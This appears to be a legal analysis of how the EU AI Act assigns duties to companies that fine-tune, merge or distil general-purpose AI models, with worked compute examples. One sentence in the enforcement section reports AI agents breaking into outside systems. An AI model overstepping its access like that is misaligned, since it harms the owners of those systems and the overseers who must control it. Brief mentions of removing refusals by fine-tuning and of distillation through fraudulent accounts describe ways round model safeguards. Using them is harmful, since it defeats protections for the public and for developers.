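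A limit of this kind makes much less sense for risk assessment. A modifier can test whether the fine-tuned model would help someone make a pathogen, but not whether the fine-tuning alone would. The EU AI Office accepted this in its April 2025 draft, which stated that a modifier should assess and reduce systemic risk "anew for the modified model", using any available information about the original. The final text omits that sentence. It discusses recital 109 only in connection with the ordinary duties, and requires a modifier in the systemic-risk class to comply with the heavier duties without mentioning a limit. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary for the public by artificialintelligenceact.eu, interprets this as requiring full compliance, which is probably right.

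Full compliance is expensive for a company that did not train the base model, because it may have to repeat the original developer's evaluations without access to that developer's records. The main way to show compliance is a voluntary code of practice, which presents another difficulty. According to the law firm Clifford Chance in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), its drafters wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers, mostly large laboratories, would have systemic-risk duties. Technical standards could eventually give modifiers another route, but the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service timeline updated in October 2026.

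Hacker and Holweg would apply Article 55 more narrowly. They think a modifier should have the systemic-risk duties only if its changes affect systemic risk, and only the ordinary duties if they significantly change some other risk the Act covers. The AI Office's draft contained a similar principle. Under the final text, a company that spent 37.5% of the original compute teaching a model Welsh would have the full set of duties even if the model's dangerous abilities didn't change. The narrower rule is better targeted, but it would save less work than it seems to, because somebody would still have to test the model to find out whether those abilities had changed.

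### What stays with the original developer

If the modifier does not become a provider, the original provider keeps its duties for the base model. Those duties may also include considering what others do with the model, depending on how far one extends the European Commission's reasoning. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot foresee how large modifications will change the risk. If so, it can presumably foresee the effect of smaller ones and should cover them in its own assessment.

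The Commission does not draw that conclusion, but the Act gives some support for it. The definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread along the value chain, and providers must assess these risks throughout a model's life. The conclusion is easy to accept for some modifications. A developer that publishes its weights can predict that someone will train the refusals away, and can test beforehand how the model behaves without them, but it cannot predict what a rival laboratory will teach the model with 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. If the base model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, both modifications fall below the threshold.

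The Commission's concept of a model's lifecycle supports the opposite conclusion, because it covers only development by the provider or on its behalf. A version made by an outsider is therefore not part of the base model's lifecycle, but if the modification falls below the threshold, it isn't a new model with its own provider either.

Orrick argues that the Act's transparency aims could fail if nobody updates a model's documentation after fine-tuning, and notes that the standard forms ask for information about modified versions. But Clifford Chance reports that the public summary of training data leaves out the data that customers use to fine-tune a model for specific purposes. It adds that a provider updates the summary when it trains its own model further. Data that an outsider adds below the threshold may therefore not appear in any public summary.

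In the 22% case, the original developer had no duty to assess systemic risk because its model was never in the systemic-risk class, whereas the 25% modifier started from a model that someone had to evaluate for systemic risk.

Hacker and Holweg argue that modifiers must sometimes become providers. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from an online forum. If the duties stopped with the original developer, nobody would have to evaluate the result or reduce its risks, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and a chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act. The Commission agrees in principle that modifiers can become providers, but fine-tuning of this kind would use far less than a third of the original compute, so the Commission would have to rely on its broader test of significant change.

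Other laws may fill part of the gap. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model can count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. The firm could be liable whether or not it is a provider under the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not cover liability. This gives modifiers a reason to be careful, but nobody has to test the model before its release.

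### How firm is the legal basis?

The rule has two parts, and the Act supports them unevenly. The first is that a modifier can become a provider. The Act itself provides for this in the case of high-risk AI systems, as *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, explains. The Act has no equivalent article for general-purpose models.

Hacker and Holweg consider two readings of this silence. The legislators may have meant to leave out modifiers of general-purpose models, since Article 25, which covers changes of provider, concerns only high-risk systems. Or recital 109 may show that they expected modifiers to have duties. Hacker and Holweg favour the second reading, partly because the original developer often does not know that anyone has fine-tuned its model. The definition of a provider also supports this reading, since a company that develops a new model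 from an old one and releases it under its own name seems to qualify. Recitals help courts interpret EU law but cannot create duties by themselves, so the second reading depends heavily on that definition.

The other part, the inherited presumption, has a weaker basis. Under Article 51(2), only cumulative compute above 10^25 FLOP triggers the presumption. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission adjust the thresholds and add other benchmarks or indicators through binding delegated acts, but the Commission put the inherited presumption in guidelines instead. In a footnote, it treats modifying a systemic-risk model above the one-third threshold as a second trigger that already applies without a delegated act.

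A modifier could object that the Commission has created a new presumption, and so a new burden of proof for companies, without following the Act's procedure. The Commission could reply that the inherited presumption rarely changes the result, because if the base model is above 10^25 FLOP, the modified model is too, and the modifier is already in the class under Article 51(2). That reply would probably succeed in the 37.5% case. It fails when the base model is below the threshold and the Commission designated it, so the modifier would have a serious argument there.

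The drafting errors would not help the Commission in court. The footnote places the compute threshold in Article 52(1), but it is in Article 51(2). The footnote also cites the wrong paragraph for the one-third line. Section 3.2.2 sends modifiers to the paragraph on when to notify for a list of what to include in a notification, but that list is in the next paragraph. A judge would have little trouble working out what the Commission meant, but the errors make the text look less carefully written.

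The guidelines do not bind providers, so the Court of Justice has the last word on these questions. However, EU courts generally expect an institution to follow its own published guidelines unless it gives reasons for departing from them. A modifier at 25% can therefore rely on the one-third test to some extent if the Commission pursues it, while a modifier at 37.5% can still argue that the test or the inherited presumption has no basis in the Act. Neither can be sure of the outcome, because the Court could also decide that a modifier becomes a provider well below a third.

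The legislators have not settled the question either, as their 2026 amendments dealt largely with missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the first requests for information, sent in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she did not name the companies. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty providers had received them. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the authorities, reports that providers with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties.

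The Commission has also threatened stronger measures. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into outside systems during the summer.

The first contested cases concern original developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, states that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to them. If either company goes to court, the judges may have to decide how far the Act reaches without considering modified models.

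No modifier is publicly known to have notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and none of these reports names a modifier among the companies that received requests. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold and notifications don't have to be made public immediately. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so a modified model classified as systemic-risk should eventually appear there under its modifier's name.

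## Does the original developer's rebuttal cover modified versions?

Under Article 52(2), a provider can contest a presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". This wording makes a rebuttal specific to one model. Modifying a model changes some of its characteristics, so an argument that was right about the original may be wrong about a modified version.

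In its guidelines, the European Commission lets a provider argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the presumption is mistaken, or that the model has those capabilities but poses no systemic risk. In both cases, the provider must supply the evidence. Safeguards do not count, because the Commission thinks a model with safeguards still poses risks that its provider must keep assessing and reducing.

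The main evidence of a model's capabilities is its benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise. A model that fell short in January 2026 would therefore fall further short by December if nobody had improved it.

If the Commission accepts the original developer's rebuttal, the model leaves the systemic-risk class and the heavier duties end when the developer learns of the decision. But the developer must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information behind it proves substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. Article 52 does not require this renotification, so the Commission plans to make it a condition of each acceptance.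 Under EU law, a decision addressed to one company binds only that company. A modifier therefore has no duty to renotify and cannot treat the original developer's acceptance as its own.

The guidelines do not discuss modified versions of a model that has left the class in this way, so much of what follows is inference. All the examples start from the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, whose one-third threshold is 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

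### The original developer improves its own model

Suppose the Commission accepted that this model was well behind the best ones, and the developer then uses 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning to improve it. The Commission treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. This implies, though the Commission does not say so, that the acceptance still covers the improved version until the Commission reverses it.

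The developer must notify again if the improvement substantially changes the facts, as it would if the model's scores came close to those of the best models. The duty also arises once a substantial change is known to be coming, so a developer that already knows what the results will be cannot wait for them. The guidelines set no deadline for notifying again, but the two-week limit for a first notification is the obvious guide.

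The Commission does not define "substantial", so a developer has to look at the facts on which the decision relied. These may include the tools and context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) that the developer expected the model to use, since the Commission advises providers to describe them. A developer that described a model without tools and later connects it to a browser and a code interpreter may have to renotify even if it has not changed the weights. The facts can also include compute, since the Commission considers how far a model's total compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In this example the total has risen from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.68 × 10^25.

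It is unclear when the heavier duties would resume if the Commission reversed its decision. After an ordinary rejection, they apply from the moment the model met the legal condition, but after a reversal the model "becomes" a systemic-risk model, which suggests a later date. The difference would matter to a developer that had already released the improved version.

### An outsider stays below the one-third threshold

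Suppose an outsider modifies the same model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the original compute. Under the one-third test, the outsider is not a provider and has no presumption to rebut. The original developer is still the provider of the base model and has to renotify if the facts change, but it is not obvious that the outsider's work changes them.

On the better reading, the original developer's rebuttal does not cover a version modified by an outsider. The Commission's decision concerned the developer's own model, whose weights have not changed, and the outsider's version is not part of that model's lifecycle. If the outsider fine-tuned the model through the developer's API, however, the developer may count as the modifier because it controls the weights. It would then have to consider notifying the Commission again, as if it had done the fine-tuning itself.

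A third party's modification can also be evidence about the base model. Suppose someone spends 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original compute, and the modified model matches the best models at finding software vulnerabilities. The base model probably had most of that ability already, and the developer's tests missed it. The information on which the rebuttal was accepted would then look substantially incomplete, which is a separate reason to renotify. If the modification had used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be much harder to tell whether the ability came from the base model or from the new training.

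Removing a model's refusals should not undermine the Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal, because the Commission never counts refusals in the developer's favor. This only holds if the developer tested the model with its refusals switched off. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will score badly on a test of that knowledge even if it could answer them. The guidelines do not require such testing for a rebuttal, although a careful developer would do it.

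The original developer may never learn about modified versions of its model. A provider of a systemic-risk model must assess risks throughout the model's life, and one way to do so is to monitor software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use it. That duty ends once the Commission accepts a rebuttal. The developer must still report certain changes, but no longer has to look for them.

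If the original developer does nothing, the Commission can still act. Even after accepting the developer's rebuttal, it can later designate the model based on its capabilities or impact. It could also find that the outsider's change was significant despite its size, which would make the outsider the provider of the modified version.

### An outsider crosses the threshold on an accepted model

An outsider that uses 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, becomes a provider under the one-third test. Under section 3.2.2 of the guidelines, it would inherit the presumption if the base model "has been classified" as a systemic-risk model. Once the Commission accepts the original developer's rebuttal, the base model is "no longer classified" as one, so the outsider has no presumption to inherit. A strict reader could object that the base model "has been" classified because it was in the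 class until then, but it would be strange for a status the Commission had withdrawn to pass to someone else.

The guidelines are less consistent when the developer conceded that its model had high-impact capabilities but persuaded the Commission that it was harmless. Under section 3.2.2, the presumption depends on the base model's class, so an outsider who modified the model would inherit no presumption. But a footnote on notification refers to modifying a model "with high-impact capabilities", which this model still has, so the outsider would have to notify the Commission.

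The conflict rarely affects the outcome, because the Commission counts the compute behind reused weights. The modified model's total is 1.68 × 10^25 FLOP, which raises a new presumption under Article 51(2) regardless of what the Commission decided about the base model. The outsider must notify within two weeks and make its own arguments. The Commission does not state this result, but it follows from combining its rules on acceptance, modifiers and compute.

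The earlier rebuttal could still be useful as evidence. The Commission has to give reasons when it accepts a rebuttal, and the principle of equal treatment in EU law would make it hard to reject a nearly identical case without explanation. An outside modifier that could cite those reasons might only need to show what its own training had changed, which would be much less work than rebutting the presumption from scratch.

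It is difficult to find out what the reasons were, or even that they exist. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but does not cover models that have left the class. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this. The Commission has been able to accept and reject rebuttals since 2 August 2025, but it does not appear to have published any acceptance decision by December 2026, though it may have accepted some rebuttals without announcing them. A model's absence from the list would not show that a rebuttal had been accepted, since its developer might never have notified the Commission.

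This secrecy affects outsiders who do not know the base model's compute. Their fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the base is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. An accepted rebuttal removes the base model from the systemic-risk class, so on a literal reading it lowers the threshold a hundredfold. For the 200-billion-parameter model, the lower threshold corresponds to about 28 billion tokens of further training, which a company with a large archive could plausibly reach. That company would become the provider of a model whose total compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and would owe the systemic-risk duties without knowing it.

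An outsider who knew about the acceptance could avoid the problem by inferring that the base model had almost certainly passed 10^25 FLOP and using that figure as a minimum estimate. The outsider's threshold would then be at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. So publishing acceptance decisions, even without the technical evidence, would save some modifiers a good deal of trouble.

### The modifier makes its own case

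If the original developer never contested the presumption, an outsider that crosses the one-third threshold inherits it. The outsider can then contest it under Article 52(2), which is open to any provider whose model meets the condition. The European Commission mentions the 10^25 threshold only as an example of a presumption that a provider may challenge, so the inherited presumption could also be open to challenge.

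A modifier can have an advantage over an original developer that has already notified the Commission, because the Commission judges a model against the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If a model came out in September 2025 and somebody modifies it in December 2026, the modifier may be able to show quite easily that the modified version trails the leaders by a wide margin. The original developer had to notify in 2025 and has no clear opportunity to make that argument now. Article 52(2) lets it present arguments with its notification, and only a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment later. A modified version could therefore leave the class while the weaker original stays in it.

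The modifier has a harder time obtaining evidence than the original developer. It can test its own model and has to submit only the capability information available to it at the time. But the Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the amount of training data, how they selected and processed it, and their training techniques. For most of the training run, only the original developer knows these things.

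The modifier could ask the original developer for the evidence behind its rebuttal. Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the voluntary code for showing compliance with the Act, signatories agree to answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, when firms that build AI systems on their models request information. The modifier must submit its notification and any arguments within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold, so even if it asks on the first day, the answer could arrive on the last. The developer also only has to share what the firm needs to integrate the model or meet its own obligations under the Act, and it can protect its trade secrets. It is doubtful whether the firm needs evidence for an optional rebuttal for either purpose.

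A related problem is that a modifier that notifies before the training run has no results to report. An original developer can forecast its model's scores with scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller training runs. A modifier that plans to narrow a model by training it to forget certain subjects will have much less to extrapolate from.

Narrowing a model may not be enough. Suppose a firm uses 40% of the base model's compute to remove its knowledge of pathogens. If the model still matches the best ones at programming and persuasion, it may well retain high-impact capabilities overall. The firm could argue instead that the model no longer poses a systemic risk, but the Commission might treat the removal as a safeguard and disregard it. The guidelines do not define where a safeguard ends and a change in capabilities begins. A sensible test would be how easily somebody else could restore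 the knowledge. If that takes only an afternoon of fine-tuning, the removal works much like a safeguard that trains the model to refuse.

A modifier that narrows a model far enough could fall outside the rules on general-purpose models, without needing an Article 52(2) argument. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. It is not a general-purpose model, however much compute went into it, because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. The same logic should apply to a modified model that has lost its general abilities. But few companies would start from an expensive general model to remove most of its abilities.

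The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers a rebuttal, and neither the Act nor the guidelines set a deadline for its decision. A modifier that has signed the Code must also finalise its safety framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A modifier that expects its rebuttal to succeed may therefore still have to do much of the work that a successful rebuttal would make unnecessary.

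### The transition period for older models

Original developers also benefit more from the transition period, which gives them until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The period also covers their later versions of those models, unless they come from a new large pre-training run, but apparently doesn't cover versions made by others. Clifford Chance therefore concludes that the rules should already apply to third parties that have significantly changed an older model since August 2025. It also notes that the Commission seems to have avoided expressly calling the result a new model, so a modifier could argue that its version still qualifies for the transition period.

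Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published less than three weeks before the guidelines, argued for the opposite outcome, that every modified version of an older model should share the original's transition period. The firm wrote that it would be "farcical" to regulate a minor change to a model that was itself exempt for two more years. It also warned that private parties could sue modifiers from August 2025 while the original developers remained protected.

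The one-third test has weakened these objections considerably, since minor changes no longer make anyone a provider. The firm's point about documentation is harder to answer. A modifier is supposed to add to the original developer's technical documentation, but for an older model that documentation need not exist until August 2027. A regulator can do little with a description of how training changed a model if it has no description of the model before the change. Few companies will have modified an older model heavily enough to face this problem, but those that have cannot solve it themselves.

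The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

During the transition period, a modifier may also have to present its rebuttal before the original developer does. The European Commission expected prompt notification in August 2025 from developers whose models were not yet on the market. Developers of older models seem to have until 2027 to notify, and so to present any arguments. An outsider who heavily modified one of these older models in 2026 would have to notify first. The Commission would then rule on the modified version before anyone had made a case about the original.

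### Derived models in the Code of Practice

Modifiers in the systemic-risk class can also reduce their workload through the Safety and Security chapter of the Code. Appendix 2 of that chapter lets a provider rely to some extent on the assessment of an earlier model if it shows that its own model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The model stays in the class, but Appendix 2, unlike Article 52(2), gives an earlier assessment a defined effect on a later version.

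An earlier draft of the Code was more generous. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, reports that the third draft would not have required a provider to repeat the safety and security measures for a "safely derived model", meaning one made from an assessed model by fine-tuning, distillation or similar methods. To qualify, the modified model had to score no higher than the original on every state-of-the-art benchmark of general capability. The submission asked to loosen this condition so that the modified model only had to score no higher in a majority of benchmark categories.

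The final text keeps the word "all" but softens it. For each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks, the European Commission's Code sets three conditions:

- The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise, compared with the reference model.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
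- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

The reference model must also either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report to the AI Office. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. An older model can therefore serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. This helps modifiers, but calling such a model "safe" somewhat overstates what is known about it.

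The condition that matters most to outsiders is that a provider needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer has this for its own models, but assumes it for an outsider only if the outsider has all the information needed to carry out the full risk assessment itself, including the weights. According to the industry submission, open-source models automatically met the transparency condition under the third draft. In the final text, downloading the weights is not enough for the assumption to apply. A modifier can still try to show that it knows enough, but it has to allow a wide safety margin for whatever it does not know.

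The provider need not compare its model with the one it modified, because the final text does not require the new model to descend from the reference model. A modifier that knows little about its base model could use another model that it knows better. However, a base model may be unsuitable as a reference if its developer successfully rebutted the presumption. The Code mostly uses "model" to mean a systemic-risk model, and a developer that no longer has systemic-risk duties has little reason to complete an assessment. If so, a model that the Commission accepted was outside the systemic-risk class would be less useful to the next provider than one whose full assessment found its risks acceptable.

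The benefits are also modest. The provider does not have to commission outside evaluators before release, or give them free access afterwards, for any risk on which its model qualifies. If the model qualifies on every risk, the provider can also skip its six-monthly report updates to the AI Office. It need not publish a summary of its safety report for a model with this status. It still has to identify the risks, evaluate the model, protect the weights, report serious incidents and justify its use of the exemption.

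A modifier that used 37.5% of the base model's compute to teach it Welsh would be a good candidate, if the model's scores on dangerous tasks did not rise. But most companies that use that much compute want a more capable model, which would usually fail the benchmark condition. Quantised versions and light fine-tunes would often pass it, but an outsider who makes one is not normally a provider and so has no duties to reduce. For now, the main users are likely to be original developers that release several versions of their own models.

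The relief can also end for reasons unrelated to the modifier. If the reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the modifier has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it had skipped. The chapter encourages developers to cooperate with modifiers but does not appear to require them to pass on such news.

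## How are distilled and merged models treated?

A fine-tuned model has one base model and retains most of what that model learned. A merged model has at least two base models, and a distilled model may share no weights with its teacher model. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines covers both merged and distilled models through its rules for counting compute. A developer that reuses weights must count the compute used to train them, while one that trains a student model on a teacher's outputs counts only the compute used to generate those outputs, and sometimes need not count that either.

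### What goes into the total

To find out whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, its provider should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The European Commission has not tried to write a complete list, since training methods change quickly, but it has settled these cases:

| Compute used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training weights that the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
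| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher in a distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model | No |
| Experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something | No |

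If a teacher model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the 100 to find the 10. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, none of that compute counts. An auditor could have trouble telling the two cases apart, for instance when a developer tries four ways of prompting the teacher and keeps only the data from the fourth.

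Excluding the teacher's training is hard to reconcile with the general rule, since that training contributes to what the student can do. The Commission says it excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data, but it gives no reason for excluding the teacher's training. The most likely reasons are that a student's developer seldom knows how much compute was used to train its teacher, and that counting this compute would put every small model that learned from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP over the threshold.

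In its April 2025 draft, the EU AI Office set no rule on teacher models, but it acknowledged that a developer who uses someone else's model or buys a data set may not know how much compute went into the data or how many samples the seller rejected. The Office would have accepted reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method. The final annex has only the general 30% margin, which is tight for a figure that may depend on information a competitor keeps secret.

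DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, advised that providers of distilled and quantised models must count the compute used to create the original model. This is right for quantised models, because their weights come from the original. It is probably also right for a distilled model that starts as a trimmed copy of its teacher, since the Commission wants providers to count any compute that directly shaped the weights. For a distilled model that starts with fresh weights, the advice contradicts the exclusion in the annex.

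### Merging two models

Suppose two models were trained independently with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, so neither is over the threshold. If somebody combines their weights, the total for the merged model is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

The merging itself takes almost no compute. Averaging two models with 200 billion parameters each needs two multiplications and an addition per parameter, or about 6 × 10^11 FLOP, which is one ten-trillionth of the compute used to train either model. This is far below the one-third threshold, and both original models were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so nobody seems to owe systemic-risk duties for the merged model.

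Someone who fine-tunes a single ordinary model can also leave this gap, but cannot take the total past about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. Merging has no such limit. For example, merging three models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

One way to close the gap would be to count the second model's training compute as part of the modification. Someone who merges model B into model A would then have added 6 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with the same amount, a share of 100%, and would become the provider. The Commission does not discuss this reading, which follows the logic of the annex but fits poorly with the one-third test, since that test concerns the compute that a modification uses. It would also make a hobbyist with a single server responsible for a systemic-risk model after a few minutes' work. The Commission could instead find that the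 merger had significantly changed the model, but it would have to show this from the model's behaviour.

The example is also less typical than it looks, because most merges combine models that descend from the same base and share much of their training compute. If a base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and two companies each fine-tuned it with another 10^24, each version has a total of 6 × 10^24. Adding the two totals gives 1.2 × 10^25 but counts the base model twice. Counting it once gives 7 × 10^24, well under the threshold.

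The Commission does not say which method it expects, but counting shared compute once is a much better reading. The same rule covers weight averaging, which developers often apply to several snapshots from one training run. If the full compute of each snapshot were counted separately, a developer that averaged ten of them would report almost ten times the compute it used.

Independently trained models are harder to combine. The AI Office's draft gave Mixture-of-Experts, a design in which a model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, as an example of combining models. The final text drops the example, perhaps because developers normally train the sub-networks together, which leaves no separate compute totals to add up. Joining separately trained models in this way would still count as combining their weights.

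The sum of the compute probably overstates what a merged model can do. Averaging leaves the number of parameters unchanged, and there is little reason to expect the merged model to match one trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the start. If a merged model did have a provider, that provider would be well placed to rebut the presumption, because the model would already be finished and the provider could submit benchmark results instead of forecasts.

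### Training a student from scratch

Suppose a company trains a new model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The training data include 10^12 tokens that the company obtained from a powerful teacher model and keeps private. The teacher has 2 × 10^11 active parameters, which are those it uses for any given token.

Generating text needs only the prediction step, about two of the six operations per parameter and token that training takes. The cost of the data is therefore

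2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

and the student's total is 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold. The teacher's own training doesn't enter into this. A teacher of the same size that took a hundred times as much compute to train would add the same 4 × 10^23.

The result can change if the company discards many of the tokens the teacher generates. If it kept only one token in ten, as in the Commission's example, the teacher generated 10^13 tokens using 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is then 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies. The total crosses the threshold once the teacher generates more than five tokens for each one the company keeps. Many commercial models reason at length before they answer and show the customer only a summary of that reasoning, so a company that buys answers may not know how many tokens the teacher generated.

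The company could also publish the data set. Under the plain wording of the annex, the 4 × 10^24 would then no longer count, and the total would fall to 8 × 10^24. The Commission might object, because its reason for the exclusion does not apply to a company that can recognise data it generated itself. If the Commission did not object, a company could leave the systemic-risk class by publishing data that competitors could use to train the same abilities into their own models.

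### Fine-tuning an existing model on a teacher's outputs

Distillation can also start from an already trained model, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch. The new model then has both a base model and a teacher, but only the base model's training counts toward the presumption.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 200-billion-parameter base model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, on 10^11 private tokens from the same teacher as before. The fine-tuning takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.3% of the base model's compute, and generating the data takes another 4 × 10^22. The total is about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. The company also used far less than one third of the base model's compute, so it is not a provider unless the Commission finds a significant change.

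A company that trains a student model from scratch is the provider of a new model and has at least the ordinary duties. Hacker and Holweg reach the same conclusion, even where the student behaves almost exactly like its teacher. The company that fine-tunes an existing model uses about 2% as much compute as the one that starts from scratch and may end up with similar abilities, but it has no duties.

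The rules are stricter for a laboratory that distils its own model. A smaller version of its systemic-risk model counts as the same model and presumably stays in the systemic-risk class, unless it comes from a new large pre-training run. A model that an outsider distils from the same original can have the same abilities and still be treated as a new model.

### Should a student inherit its teacher's presumption?

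Hacker and Holweg think distillation and reinforcement learning may soon make high compute thresholds obsolete. They argue that a model distilled from one above a threshold "basically" inherits its capabilities, and should count as having them "barring evidence to the contrary". Their argument is about the lower threshold, at which a model counts as general-purpose. But they compare the problem with systemic-risk designation, and the reasoning also applies easily to the 10^25 threshold.

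The argument for such a rule is that compute is only a proxy for capabilities, and distillation makes it an unreliable one. The better the teacher's data, the less compute a student needs to reach a given level of capability, so the most successful distillations look the least worrying when judged by compute. The burden would also fall on a suitable party, since the student's developer chose the teacher, knows roughly what it asked the teacher to produce, and can test the result.

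But a student learns only what its training data cover. One trained on customer-service dialogues need not learn any virology, whereas a copy of the teacher's weights contains everything the teacher learned, including what nobody has asked it about. Hacker and Holweg note that a student can differ from its teacher in how reliably it reasons, how often it makes things up and how sensitive it is to its inputs, and they treat this as a reason to regard the student as a new model. These differences are also a reason not to assume that the student has the teacher's abilities, though they could make the student more dangerous as well as less.

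Another difficulty is deciding how much distillation should trigger the presumption. Most new models are trained on some text that other models wrote, because the web is full of it. A rule covering any use of a teacher's outputs would therefore apply to nearly every new model, and a rule with a minimum share would need a threshold that nobody has justified. The current law is also an obstacle, because Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act refers only to the student's own cumulative compute. Legislators can add a distillation clause, as New York's did in the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier models that they passed in 2025.

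Inheriting the presumption makes most sense for a student model that learned mainly from one known systemic-risk model across a wide range of subjects, and much less for a model trained on a few million examples of good coding style from several teachers.

### How much ability transfers?

Some of the clearest measurements of distillation come from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1. The 32-billion-parameter model then solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it solved 47%.

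If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, far less than 1% of the compute needed to train such a base model. So a teacher can pass on a good deal of one ability with very little compute, though a smaller student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 28.9% of the same problems. These results cover school mathematics and come from a laboratory distilling its own model, so they do not show how well a student would learn dangerous knowledge that a teacher's safeguards are meant to withhold.

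The official claims from 2026 are larger and less precise. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, asserts that distilling American models lets Chinese companies develop frontier models in significantly less time and for less money. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development but does not measure how much any student model improved. It also objects that the $5.6 million DeepSeek gave as its training cost leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The Commission's annex would count part of what that figure omits, namely the compute that generated the data.

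### The dispute over American models

American laboratories began to make detailed accusations of distillation in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Fortune (2026), the campaigns concentrated on complex reasoning, coding and tool use. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations the same month.

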